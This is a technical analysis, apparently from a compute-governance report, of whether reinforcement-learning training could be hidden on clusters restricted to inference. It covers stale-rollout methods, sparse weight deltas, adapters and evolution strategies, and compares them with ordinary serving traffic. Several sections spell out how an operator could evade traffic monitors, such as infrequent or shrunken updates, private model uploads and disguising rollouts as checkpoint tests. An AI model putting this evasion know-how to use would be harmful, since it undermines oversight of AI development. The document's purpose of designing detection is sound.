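Doubling the interval therefore halved the highest safe learning rate. An unstable run could look stable at first, and lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse. At a rate of 10⁻⁶ it came after 32 updates, and at 10⁻⁷ after 320. But with an interval of 32 and a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the 3-billion-parameter model trained stably for about 1,400 updates.

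An operator using unmodified GRPO can thus send new weights less often by learning more slowly. If progress is roughly proportional to the distance the weights move, sending them a quarter as often would take about four times as many training updates and rollouts for the same progress. That would be a serious drawback under a cap on total computing. But I doubt the rule extends to much longer intervals. Zheng and colleagues' clipped GRPO lost accuracy with rollouts 256 updates old but did not collapse, so the boundary must depend on other details of the setup. Changes to the algorithm also avoid most of the extra updates and rollouts.

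### Lags of hundreds of updates

Zheng and colleagues trained six models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on rollouts that were 256 updates old. With unmodified GRPO, average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks fell by 2.6 to 10.6 percentage points. They then replaced ordinary clipping with M2PO, which calculates (log r)² for each token that clipping could affect and drops the tokens with the largest values until the average falls below 0.04. A token with r = 2 has a value of 0.48, but many such tokens can stay in the batch if r is close to 1 for most of the others. With M2PO and old rollouts, five of the six models did better than with GRPO and fresh rollouts, and the sixth came within half a point. On coding problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model also performed about as well as with fresh rollouts.

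That experiment shows that a model can learn from old data, but it doesn't test infrequent weight updates, because the workers still received new weights at every step and only the use of the rollouts was delayed. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) does test them. Its method, μ-GRPO, divides 4,096 optimizer updates into four stages. At the start of each stage, the workers load the current policy and generate all the rollouts for the next 1,024 updates. They load weights four times in total, while standard GRPO would refresh them 1,024 times over the same run. The first load is the starting model, so only three of the four contain new weights.

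When Tian and colleagues widened the clipping range from between 0.8 and 1.2 to between 0 and 5, fast early learning returned, but training then collapsed. They traced the collapse to failed rollouts. Training makes the tokens of a failed rollout less likely, and after hundreds of updates on rollouts from the same old version, some become almost impossible under the current policy. The tokens after them continue text that the policy would almost never write, but GRPO still learns from these later tokens because their own ratios look normal. μ-GRPO therefore drops a failed rollout entirely if any of its tokens has a ratio below a threshold such as 0.0001.

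The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for some of the models in the two studies. The studies used different benchmarks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Staleness in updates | GRPO, fresh rollouts | GRPO, old rollouts | Modified method, old rollouts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 256–259 | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 256–259 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 | Zheng and colleagues |
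| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 256–259 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 | Zheng and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 0–1,023 | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | Tian and colleagues |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0–1,023 | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | Tian and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 0–1,023 | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | Tian and colleagues |

"Fresh" here means zero to three updates old. Both studies report the checkpoint with the best average on the test benchmarks, so their scores don't reflect any later decline in a run. But the two teams' results partly confirm each other. Tian and colleagues ran M2PO at their own, longer interval, and on each of their five models it scored within 1.4 points of standard GRPO or beat it.

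*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) drops importance ratios. Its method, OAPL, uses the old version's rollouts to calculate how likely each one should become, and trains the policy toward that target. In the bug-fixing example, with two passes in eight attempts and the method's strength setting at 1, each successful rollout should become about 1.9 times as likely as under the old version, and each failed one about 0.7 times as likely. The target stays fixed while the policy changes, so the trainer can reuse the same rollouts for many updates.

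They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and updated the rollout workers' weights every 50 iterations. Over three runs, the model outperformed one trained with GRPO on rollouts at most one iteration old on all three sets of benchmarks. Training also remained stable when they updated the weights every 100 iterations.

Tian and colleagues developed their method to speed up training, not to hide it, and it cut total running time by a factor of 1.53 on average. In a test with separate trainer and rollout chips, the trainer's idle time fell from 24.2% to 0.6%. Honest developers may therefore adopt methods like these too.

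### From staleness to a reload interval

At the running example's five minutes per step, workers updated every eight steps receive a delivery of new weights every 40 minutes, and workers updated every 256 steps receive one about every 21 hours. The third column of the table shows how many deliveries a monitor could observe in the 28 hours that a thousand H100s would need to reach the MIRI draft's limit.

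| Steps between updates | Time between updates | Updates in 28 hours | Closest test | Cost in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | about 340 | Ordinary practice | None |
| 8 | 40 minutes | 42 | Yang and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | Collapse without changes, about 1 point with them |
| 50 | 4.2 hours | 6 | Ritter and colleagues, 4 billion | None found |
| 64 | 5.3 hours | 5 | Zheng and colleagues, up to 32 billion | 2.6–10.6 points with GRPO, at most 0.5 with M2PO |
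| 256 | 21.3 hours | 1 | Tian and colleagues, 1.7–8 billion | From 2.1 points worse to 2.5 better with μ-GRPO |

The last two rows convert optimizer updates to steps, at four updates per step. With 16 updates per step, as in *Laminar*, Tian and colleagues' interval would be 64 steps, or 5.3 hours.

An interval of about five hours has reasonable support. Three teams reached or passed the equivalent lag with different methods, one of them using a 32-billion-parameter model. The evidence for the 21-hour interval comes from models of at most 8 billion parameters. The largest model in these long-lag tests would take up about 64 GB at two bytes per weight, far less than the 1 TB in the running example. Zheng and colleagues' losses with unmodified GRPO show no clear trend with model size, so there is no particular reason to expect large models to tolerate less lag. However, most very large models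 use a mixture-of-experts design, which adds the mismatch that Yang and colleagues had to correct.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that all of these long-lag tests used mathematics or self-contained coding problems, which a model answers in one piece of text. An agent that works for hours makes many more choices in a row, and a small change in the policy could alter an early choice and lead the agent into situations that don't appear in the old rollouts.

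Agent tasks would also let the operator wait much longer between updates for the same staleness in steps. At 22.4 minutes per step, as in Yao and He's run, eight steps take about three hours, 64 take about a day and 256 take about four days. Wang and colleagues recorded 94 minutes per step for their largest model. At that rate, the whole 28-hour run would contain only about 18 steps, so an operator who could tolerate a lag of 18 steps would never need to update the workers.

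Full updates would still show up in the total traffic. Sending 1 TB every 21.3 hours averages about 13 MB per second for each copy of the model, roughly nine times MIRI's figure for text. To hide them, the operator would also need to shrink the updates.

### Training with one update, or none

Some training methods need new weights so rarely that the update interval is no longer a useful measure. In rejection sampling, the workers use a fixed model to generate many attempts at each task. The operator trains on the successful attempts as if they were ordinary text, and may then load the improved model for another round. Each new round needs one weight update, however many rollouts it includes.

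Ritter and colleagues' coding experiment had this pattern, although it used OAPL and so also learned from failures. They had a 14-billion-parameter model generate eight answers to each problem in a training set, discarded the problems it never solved, and trained it on the rest for about 400 updates. The updated model then answered 4,000 of the problems again, and they trained it on those answers for four more passes. The workers needed new weights only once. On the LiveCodeBench coding test, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model that other developers had trained from the same starting point with 650 steps of GRPO. Its training used about 200,000 rollouts, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000.

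The comparison slightly favors the new method. Ritter and colleagues chose the best of four checkpoints, and they could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so they compared against the lower score they measured themselves. Even so, one update did about as well as a conventional run with hundreds of steps. Plain rejection sampling might do less well, since it discards whatever the model could learn from failed attempts.

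Offline RL goes one step further and trains only on stored rollouts from the starting model. Tian and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model while varying the number of stages and keeping the total at 4,096 updates:

| Stages | New versions sent to the workers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 47.3% |
| 4 | 3 | 48.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 46.1% |
| 1 | 0 | 45.7% |

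Standard GRPO, with 1,024 refreshes, reached 47.3%. Never updating the workers lowered the score by 1.6 points to 45.7%, still well above the 41.8% that unmodified GRPO reached with four stages. Training on a smaller fixed set, with eight answers to each problem, reached 44.2% at best.

A frozen model probably holds learning back because it can only supply solutions it can already find. If it never solves a problem, all eight attempts fail and the trainer has nothing to reinforce. After some training, the policy may solve a few of those problems, but its successes can't enter the data until the workers load the new weights. Never updating should therefore hurt learning more in longer runs with problems further beyond the starting model's abilities, and 4,096 updates on one small model is a weak test of that.

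The frozen model can also be stronger than the one being trained. In distillation, a developer trains a model on text written by a better model, the teacher, whose weights stay fixed. Tian and colleagues' starting models included a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had already distilled from its much larger R1 model. After standard GRPO, the distilled version averaged 66.1%, against 47.3% for the ordinary one. Some of the difference may come from the longer answers that the distilled model could write (8,000 tokens instead of 4,000), but the gap is far larger than any gain from more frequent weight updates in these experiments. Distillation requires access to a better teacher, so it helps a developer who is catching up more than one at the frontier.

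A cluster that runs a fixed teacher or starting model receives no new weights after the first load, so counting updates could not distinguish it from a chatbot service, even if every token it generated were used to train another model.

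## How small can a weight update be made?

Developers can shrink a weight update to about 1–2% of the model's size without losing information, because most of the weights stored on the rollout workers don't change from one RL step to the next. Training a small adapter instead of the whole model can shrink the update further. With evolution strategies, a less common family of training methods, the workers can compute the new weights themselves, so developers don't need to send a weight update.

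Developers built these methods to save bandwidth and memory, not to hide anything. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites an RL run spread over several sites in which delivering a 32-billion-parameter model (62 GB) to the rollout workers took 14 minutes on average. Smaller updates would have given those workers more recent weights and less idle time, but would also have made the run harder to detect from the workers' incoming traffic.

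### Why most stored weights stay the same

A trainer usually keeps two copies of each weight. The optimizer adjusts a 32-bit copy, and the model runs on a copy rounded to the 16-bit bf16 format. Rollout workers use only the rounded copy, so the trainer doesn't have to send them changes that disappear in the rounding.

A bf16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its mantissa. The exponent selects a range between two powers of two, and the mantissa selects one of 2⁷ = 128 evenly spaced values in that range. Rounding goes to the nearest value, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size usually leaves the stored number as it was. Take a weight of 0.02 and an update of 0.000003:

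1. The weight lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where neighboring bf16 values are about 0.000122 apart.
2. The nearest of them is 0.020020, so that is what the workers store.
3. The update moves the trainer's precise copy from 0.020000 to 0.020003. The nearest bf16 value is still 0.020020, and the workers need nothing new.
4. The stored value changes only when the precise copy passes 0.020081, halfway to the next bf16 value. That takes 27 updates in the same direction.

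The small changes aren't lost, because the precise copy accumulates them until they add up to a visible one.

A typical RL update changes a weight by 3 × 10⁻⁶. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so each step moves the weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and found that training became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Pre-training uses learning rates 100 to 1,000 times higher than RL, so its updates would much more often be large enough to change the stored weight after rounding.

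At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a single update should normally change only weights smaller than about 0.00077 in magnitude. Miahi and Belilovsky examined five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median weight magnitude was between 0.010 and 0.018, and only 2.4–5.2% of weights were below the cutoff. They measured an even smaller share of stored values changing, about 1% per step, partly because many weights are pushed up in one step and down in the next. Even in the step with the most changes, out of 400, more than 98% of the values stayed the same.

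Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, found at least 98% of values unchanged in models of up to 671 billion parameters. They also tried five kinds of RL on a 30-billion-parameter model, including one with agent tasks, and between 99.3% and 99.4% of the bf16 values stayed the same in each. Over 99% of the trainer's more precise copies of the values did change, but rounding removed most of these changes before they reached the workers.

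The size of an update therefore depends heavily on the number format. In the same 30-billion-parameter model, 2.4% of values changed in FP16, 0.6% in bf16 (also 16-bit, but with a shorter mantissa), and 0.07% in 8-bit FP8. An operator who serves the model at low precision gets smaller updates as a side effect.

### From changed weights to bytes

A sparse delta has to give the position of each changed weight as well as its new value. The changes are scattered, even in a mixture-of-experts model, where a batch may not use every expert. Hu, Zhao and colleagues found that, over ten consecutive steps, 98% of the expert weight matrices had at least one change in every step, so the sender could skip few of them.

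In the simplest encoding, a position takes four bytes and a bf16 value two, so each changed weight costs six bytes instead of two. If a share ρ of the weights changes, then

size of delta / size of model = 3ρ

Hu, Zhao and colleagues reduce this to about 1.6ρ by storing the gaps between positions in two bytes each and compressing the values to about 1.2 bytes each. If 1% of the 1 TB model's half a trillion weights change, the delta is 30 GB in the simple encoding and 16 GB in the compact one. The 20 GB in the running example is between the two.

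Developers have measured reductions of this size. Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for customers, reports an average delta of 20.3 GiB for a 1,024 GiB model. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes an open-source version and tests it on a much smaller model.

| Model | Full update | Sparse delta | Reduction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 1.2 GB | 20–35 MB | 34–60 times | Hugging Face |
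| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 14 GB | 108 MB | 130 times | Miahi and Belilovsky |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 31 GB (projected, simple encoding) | 43 times | Hu, Zhao and colleagues |
| Model of about 1 TB | 1,024 GiB | 20.3 GiB | 50 times | Fireworks AI |

The 7-billion-parameter result comes from a live run over the public internet, in which anonymous volunteers' machines generated the rollouts. The run used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a third of the rate in the controlled tests, which helps explain its small deltas. The policy still improved by about 50 percentage points on both mathematics and coding.

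Fireworks AI sells this service, so its figure deserves some caution, but one of its customers reports even smaller updates. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the trainer uploaded a compressed difference to a shared folder in Amazon's S3 cloud storage after every step, and each difference was "a handful of gigabytes". Fireworks AI ran the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Each cluster downloaded the differences independently and had no direct connection to the trainer.

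Composer 2 is the closest public example of what an inference-only rule would have to catch. An inference company's machines did the rollout work, and its network logs might record only downloads from a commercial storage service that many honest customers also use. Hugging Face's version makes the same arrangement available to anyone with a single GPU. In its demonstration, the trainer, the rollout server and the word game the model was learning ran on three unconnected machines. One update took 9.4 seconds, but the server stopped generating for only 1.1 seconds.

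How much further FP8 could shrink an update is uncertain. If only 0.07% of values changed, a 1 TB model in FP8 would need a delta of about 2 GB. But the deltas for the Fireworks AI model, which Hugging Face describes as FP8, were ten times that size. In *Faster RL Weight Transfers*, an engineer who blogs as jonahsamost compressed FP8 updates 115-fold for ordinary models but only about 60-fold for a mixture-of-experts model, which would mean about 17 GB for 1 TB. The compression method was fast but fairly weak, so an operator willing to use a slower method could probably do better.

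Compression isn't always worth the trouble. On two servers with a fast connection, it made jonahsamost's updates at most 1.6 times as fast, because compressing and unpacking used up most of the time saved. Better scheduling of uncompressed transfers made them about three times as fast. Developers whose trainer is next to the rollout workers may therefore keep sending full updates, while those with a distant trainer have a strong reason to compress. This makes monitoring at a cluster's boundary harder, because the updates that cross it come from distant trainers.

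### Combining several steps

An operator who updates the workers every eighth step must send every weight that changed over those eight steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found that these weights make up less than 2% of the model. They would make up 8% if each step changed a different 1% of the weights.

The overlap arises because the same weights keep changing. Very small weights change often, and a weight near a rounding boundary can cross it and cross back. In the 30-billion-parameter model, about half of the values that changed early in the run had already changed in a previous step, and by the tenth step about three quarters had. Eight steps of the 1 TB model would therefore need at most about 32 GB in the compact encoding, or 4 GB per step.

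Over longer intervals, more of the weights change. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which RL changed between 5% and 30% of a model's weights between widely spaced checkpoints. For the 1 TB model, that would mean a delta of roughly 80 to 480 GB. Sending 20 GB every four hours, as considered earlier, is realistic if the trainer completes only three steps in that time, but probably not if it completes 48.

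A sparse delta is also useless without the version it modifies. A worker that joins late, or crashes and restarts, needs a complete copy of some earlier version and every delta since. Operators therefore publish full snapshots periodically. Hugging Face's software does so at every tenth update by default. Fireworks AI reports that deltas reduced traffic by 94% over 50 steps. Deltas alone would have reduced it by 98%, so the difference implies about two full snapshots in that window.

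Snapshots bring back much of the traffic that deltas remove. If the 1 TB model's workers downloaded a snapshot at every tenth update, the average would rise from 20 GB per step to 118 GB. But a worker that has received every delta doesn't need snapshots. Miahi and Belilovsky's deltas contain the new values, not differences to add, so errors don't build up from one update to the next, and a checksum confirms that each rebuilt copy is exact. An operator trying to avoid attention could keep one current copy on a spare machine in the building and start new workers from that.

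### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. Where the model has a weight matrix W, it uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices. Their shared dimension, called the rank, sets the adapter's size. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter for it has 8,192 at rank 1 and about 262,000 at rank 32. The workers load W once, and after each step the operator sends only B and A.

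Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that in RL on mathematics problems, using models with 8 billion parameters, adapters learned as well as full training, even at rank 1. The paper attributes this to how little information RL provides per rollout. A pass or a fail carries at most one bit, so a run with 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for one of these models has 3 million parameters, easily enough to store that information, though this does not show that training will find the right values.

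Other results are less favorable to adapters. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small reasoning models that averaged 40.5% on mathematics benchmarks before RL. Full training raised this to 44.9% and a rank-32 adapter to 42.5%. Rank-1 adapters severely limited learning. However, they used one learning rate for every method, while Thinking Machines tuned each separately and found that adapters need a rate about ten times higher than full training. Using a single rate probably put the standard adapter at a disadvantage. DoRA, an adapter variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 46.6%, more than full training.

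In *SRPO* (2026), adapters scored about 1 to 4 percentage points below full training on models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) warns that bigger adapters aren't always safer. High-rank adapters collapsed during RL on Qwen3-8B, though in a test with only one random seed, and results varied across base models.

Adapters also work on very large models. LMSYS (2026) used one to train Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and raised its score on AIME 2024 from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours. LMSYS did not compare this with full training, and AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about ten more correct answers.

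Whether an adapter saves bandwidth depends on its rank. The rank-1 adapter takes up about 6 MB, or 0.04% of its base model. A rank-64 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model in *SRPO* has 52 million parameters and takes up about 104 MB, almost the same size as the sparse delta for a 7-billion-parameter model. Nearly every value in an adapter changes at each step, according to Hu, Zhao and colleagues, so sending only the changes wouldn't help.

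Over long intervals, though, an adapter has a clear advantage because its size stays the same however many steps have passed since the last delivery. A new worker needs only the original model and the latest adapter, so there is no need to maintain a chain of deltas or send snapshots.

An adapter can be as small as 26 bytes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics by adjusting only 13 numbers, which raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%. The method combines those numbers with fixed random matrices and matrices computed from the original weights to produce changes throughout the model. Workers could hold all of these matrices in advance.

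On harder mathematics, small adapters came close to full training for one starting model and fell short for another:

| Parameters trained | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| About 7.6 billion (full training) | 55.2% | 59.5% |

These results may reflect properties of Qwen models more than of RL in general. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed more parameters for the same gain, and they suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. If so, a few numbers could be enough to bring out an ability the model already had, while teaching it something new might take many more. The experiment also didn't send a 26-byte update to a rollout worker. The serving software didn't support such small adapters, so the researchers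 merged each one into the full weights first.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies improve a model by trial and error, without gradients. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) describes the basic procedure. In each round, the operator makes N copies of the model and adds different random noise to the weights of each. Every copy attempts the tasks and receives a score. The weights then move toward the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

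new weights = old weights + α · (1/N) · Σₙ Rₙ εₙ

Here εₙ is the noise added to copy n, Rₙ is that copy's score relative to the others, and α is the learning rate. If the noise raised a weight in the best copies and lowered it in the worst, the update raises that weight.

A computer generates such noise from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same noise. Workers can therefore share seeds and scores instead of weights. With 100 copies, and four bytes each for the seed and the score, a round requires 800 bytes. Each worker regenerates the noise for all 100 copies, applies the formula and gets the same new model. This takes extra computing and requires the workers' arithmetic to match.

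The method needs only forward passes (*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, 2026), so there is no trainer to find either. Running many slightly different models is normally slow because serving software is efficient only when many requests share the same weights. But *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes a version in which every request in a batch can have different noise without slowing generation.

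How well this works on language models is still in dispute. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* reported a large advantage over GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) used the same implementation on two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and found no such advantage, with evolution strategies scoring within 3–4 percentage points of GRPO. Models trained with evolution strategies also lost more of their earlier abilities than those trained with GRPO. According to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026), the forgetting study attributed this loss to larger and less sparse weight changes.

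Evolution strategies came within a few points of GRPO without gradients, but only with small models learning narrow tasks. None of these results shows that they could train a 1 TB model on long agent tasks. For now, a cheater is more likely to use sparse deltas or adapters, which developers already use on models with trillions of parameters.

### Compressed updates compared with text

The running example's 67 MB per second for each copy of the model is a fiftieth of the traffic from full updates, but still about 48 times the 1.4 MB per second that MIRI estimates for a 72-GPU node's text. The other methods cover a wide range:

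| What the operator sends | Size | Interval | Average per copy | Multiple of MIRI's token traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1 TB | 5 minutes | 3.3 GB/s | 2,400 |
| Sparse deltas, with every tenth update a full snapshot | 118 GB on average | 5 minutes | 393 MB/s | 280 |
| Sparse delta | 20 GB | 5 minutes | 67 MB/s | 48 |
| Sparse delta covering 8 steps | up to 32 GB | 40 minutes | up to 13 MB/s | up to 10 |
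| Sparse delta covering 256 steps | 80–480 GB | 21.3 hours | 1–6 MB/s | 0.7–4.5 |
| Adapter, 1% of the model | 10 GB | 5 minutes | 33 MB/s | 24 |
| Adapter, 0.04% of the model | 400 MB | 5 minutes | 1.3 MB/s | 1 |
| Adapter, 1% of the model, every 64 steps | 10 GB | 5.3 hours | 0.5 MB/s | 0.4 |

The adapter rows assume that the ratio of adapter size to model size is the same for a 1 TB model as for much smaller models.

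A monitor at the boundary of a large cluster has less margin than the table suggests, because many copies of the model can share one download. A thousand GPUs would make up about 14 of MIRI's nodes, with combined text traffic of roughly 19 MB per second. If they shared one download, full updates would be about 170 times the text traffic, but sparse deltas at every step would be only about three and a half times the text traffic.

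A detector based on volume would therefore still catch an operator who sends full updates or regular snapshots, and probably one who sends an ordinary sparse delta to a small cluster after every step. It would miss small adapters and most updates sent only a few times a day, unless the monitor knows precisely how much traffic to expect.

Better knowledge of ordinary traffic would make weight updates much easier to detect. MIRI's figure is generous, and the estimate for an average Google rack was only about 20 KB per second, or 200 KB per second for a thousand H100s. A shared sparse delta at every step would produce more than 300 times as much traffic as that, and even the 0.04% adapter would produce more than six times as much. But the estimate covers only text, so customers who upload photographs, recordings or large files could raise the baseline enough to hide an adapter again.

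## When does ordinary model serving also load new weights?

Many lawful servers load weights all day, which the comparisons so far have left out by setting weight updates only against text. These servers mostly reload models they have run before, whereas every RL step produces weights that no rollout worker has run. A monitor who can tell a new load from a repeated one therefore has a much better signal than one who only counts bytes. However, a few lawful services also load new weights several times a day, so new weights alone don't prove that a cluster is running RL.

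### Starting, moving and restarting models

*InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) lists the ordinary reasons for loading a model. A provider may load a rarely used model only when a customer asks for it, start more copies of a busy one, restart a copy after a crash, or install changed weights or settings. Only a model's first load and a change of weights bring in new weights. Startup takes about 50 seconds for models under 10 billion parameters and about 300 seconds for models above 400 billion.

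Serverless platforms load models especially often. They start a copy of a model when requests arrive and stop it when the requests end, so the same chips run many models over time (*Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work*, 2026). *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) provides a year of records from one such platform, with 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models. The platform ran 875,921 serving instances, each a running copy of a model. If each instance loaded its weights once, the platform averaged about 2,400 loads a day, or 95 per model over the year. Even if every model was new to the platform that year, only about 1% of these loads were first loads.

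Providers that keep many models on one pool of chips can switch between them even more often. In *Prism*, Yu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that the set of models with active requests changed 54 to 766 times an hour in records from three multi-model services. Not every change requires loading weights, because an idle model can stay in memory, but a provider short of memory has to swap some models out.

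*Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme case, a system at Alibaba Cloud in which a chip generates text for one model for at most about four seconds and may then switch to another. This lets 47 models share 213 chips instead of the 1,192 they needed before. The models on Alibaba's service average 25.1 GB. A chip that switched to a model of that size every four seconds would load about 6.3 GB per second, nearly twice the rate of full 1 TB updates every five minutes. But the weights normally come from a cache in the server's own memory, so a monitor at the edge of the cluster would not detect these loads.

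Other systems move known weights within the cluster. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving*, put idle copies of a model to sleep and reload their weights within seconds when demand returns. *OServe* (2026) sends weights from chip to chip over the fast internal network when the provider rearranges its copies of a model. This traffic would look much like a direct transfer from a trainer, although the weights do not change.

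Ordinary loads that cross the boundary can also bring in far more data than an RL run. If the models on the serverless platform were as large as Alibaba's average, and every load came from storage outside the boundary, 2,400 loads a day would bring in about 60 TB, compared with 5.8 TB a day for the running example's compressed updates. Counting bytes would probably not reveal the run on such a platform.

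### Adapters, releases and checkpoint tests

Adapters make ordinary loads smaller and can make them more frequent. A provider can keep one base model on its chips and choose a different customer's adapter for each request. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026), a survey of 62 papers on such systems, notes that vLLM and SGLang can load and unload adapters while running. Among public adapters for base models with 8 billion parameters, the median file is 160 MiB, about 1% of the size of the base model. An RL update sent as an adapter would be the same kind of file, often of similar size.

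A few popular adapters usually get most of the requests. Kliukovkin cites a company with more than a thousand adapters for one model in one region, where the top five received over 70% of requests. The company's records in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) show 250,138 requests to five adapters in eight hours. Adapters that busy can stay in memory, while the server loads rarer ones on request and unloads them afterward.

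Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model requests that identifies the adapter used, so the best available count comes from image generation. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 days of data from an Alibaba service. Requests used 874 different adapters a total of 16,709 times, so about 5% of the uses were first uses. New adapters would make up a larger share of loads, because a popular adapter that is already in memory doesn't need loading again.

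When a company releases a new model, its servers load weights that no customer-facing server has run before. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say that most providers release a new model only every few months. Installing a release on 1,000 servers causes 1,000 loads but adds only one new version.

Checkpoint testing is much harder to distinguish from RL. During a training run, a developer saves the model at intervals and may send each saved version, or checkpoint, to an inference cluster for testing. The cluster then receives a steady series of new weights, runs the same kinds of tasks that RL uses, and scores the results. The only difference may be whether the scores go back to a trainer. Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) describes a platform that exports each new version of an adapter in one format, which its inference servers can use to generate rollouts, run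 tests or answer customers.

An inference-only rule should therefore specify whether testing an unfinished model counts as inference. If testing counts, a cheater can describe rollouts as tests. A partial safeguard would be to allow only a fixed set of test tasks and limit how many times the cluster may run each checkpoint on them, since RL needs far more attempts than a routine test.

### Telling repeated weights from new ones

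Suppose a server loads model A in the morning, model B at noon and model A again in the evening. If the models are the same size, network counters record three similar loads, but a monitor who can identify the weights sees A, B, A. An RL worker would instead load successive versions of one model, A₁, A₂, A₃, and would seldom reload an old version, because that would make the rollouts staler.

A cryptographic hash can identify weights without revealing them. It turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing even one weight gives a completely different number. If the hash of the weights in memory matches one on record, the load was a repeat. If it doesn't, the monitor needs more information before calling the weights new:

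- **What the server did to the file.** Converting a model to lower precision, or splitting it over eight chips instead of four, changes the stored bytes. The monitor needs to hash a standard form of the model, or check that the conversion started from a known one.
- **What the worker ended up running.** A hash of a sparse delta identifies only the changes. The monitor needs the hash of the rebuilt model, or of an adapter together with its base model.
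- **What other machines have run.** A busy model that spreads to an extra server is new to that server but not to the provider. The monitor needs a shared record, kept long enough to include models that customers use only a few times a year.

Network traffic alone can't show whether the weights have changed. Encryption can make two transfers of the same model look unrelated, and a sender can split the file differently each time. The monitor needs a measurement from inside the server that the operator can't falsify, which is much more demanding than counting bytes on a cable.

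A monitor with access to the weights could also check how the versions are related. Because an RL step changes so few stored values, a series in which each version differs slightly from the one before suggests that someone is still training the model. Versions that two customers trained separately from the same base model would resemble the base, but they wouldn't form such a series. Checkpoint testing could also produce one, so this test can reveal that training is happening somewhere without proving that the cluster is helping with it.

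A cheater on a serverless platform could upload each policy version as a separate private model. Of the 9,174 models in Nixon and colleagues' records, 5,252 were private, so an unfamiliar private model is not suspicious in itself. But even if every model was new that year, the whole platform averaged only about 25 new model names a day. An RL run with five-minute steps would add 288 a day if it updated its workers after every step. If it updated them every 64 steps, it would add only four or five, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary customers' uploads.

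### Products that learn from their users

Cursor's coding tool includes Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it with RL on whether users accept the suggestions. In the simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

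0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to deliver a checkpoint to users and collect the data for the next training step. The company updates the model this often to keep the training on-policy.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, in addition to training on simulated tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor deploys a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version for regressions and deploys it. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in users'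 code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

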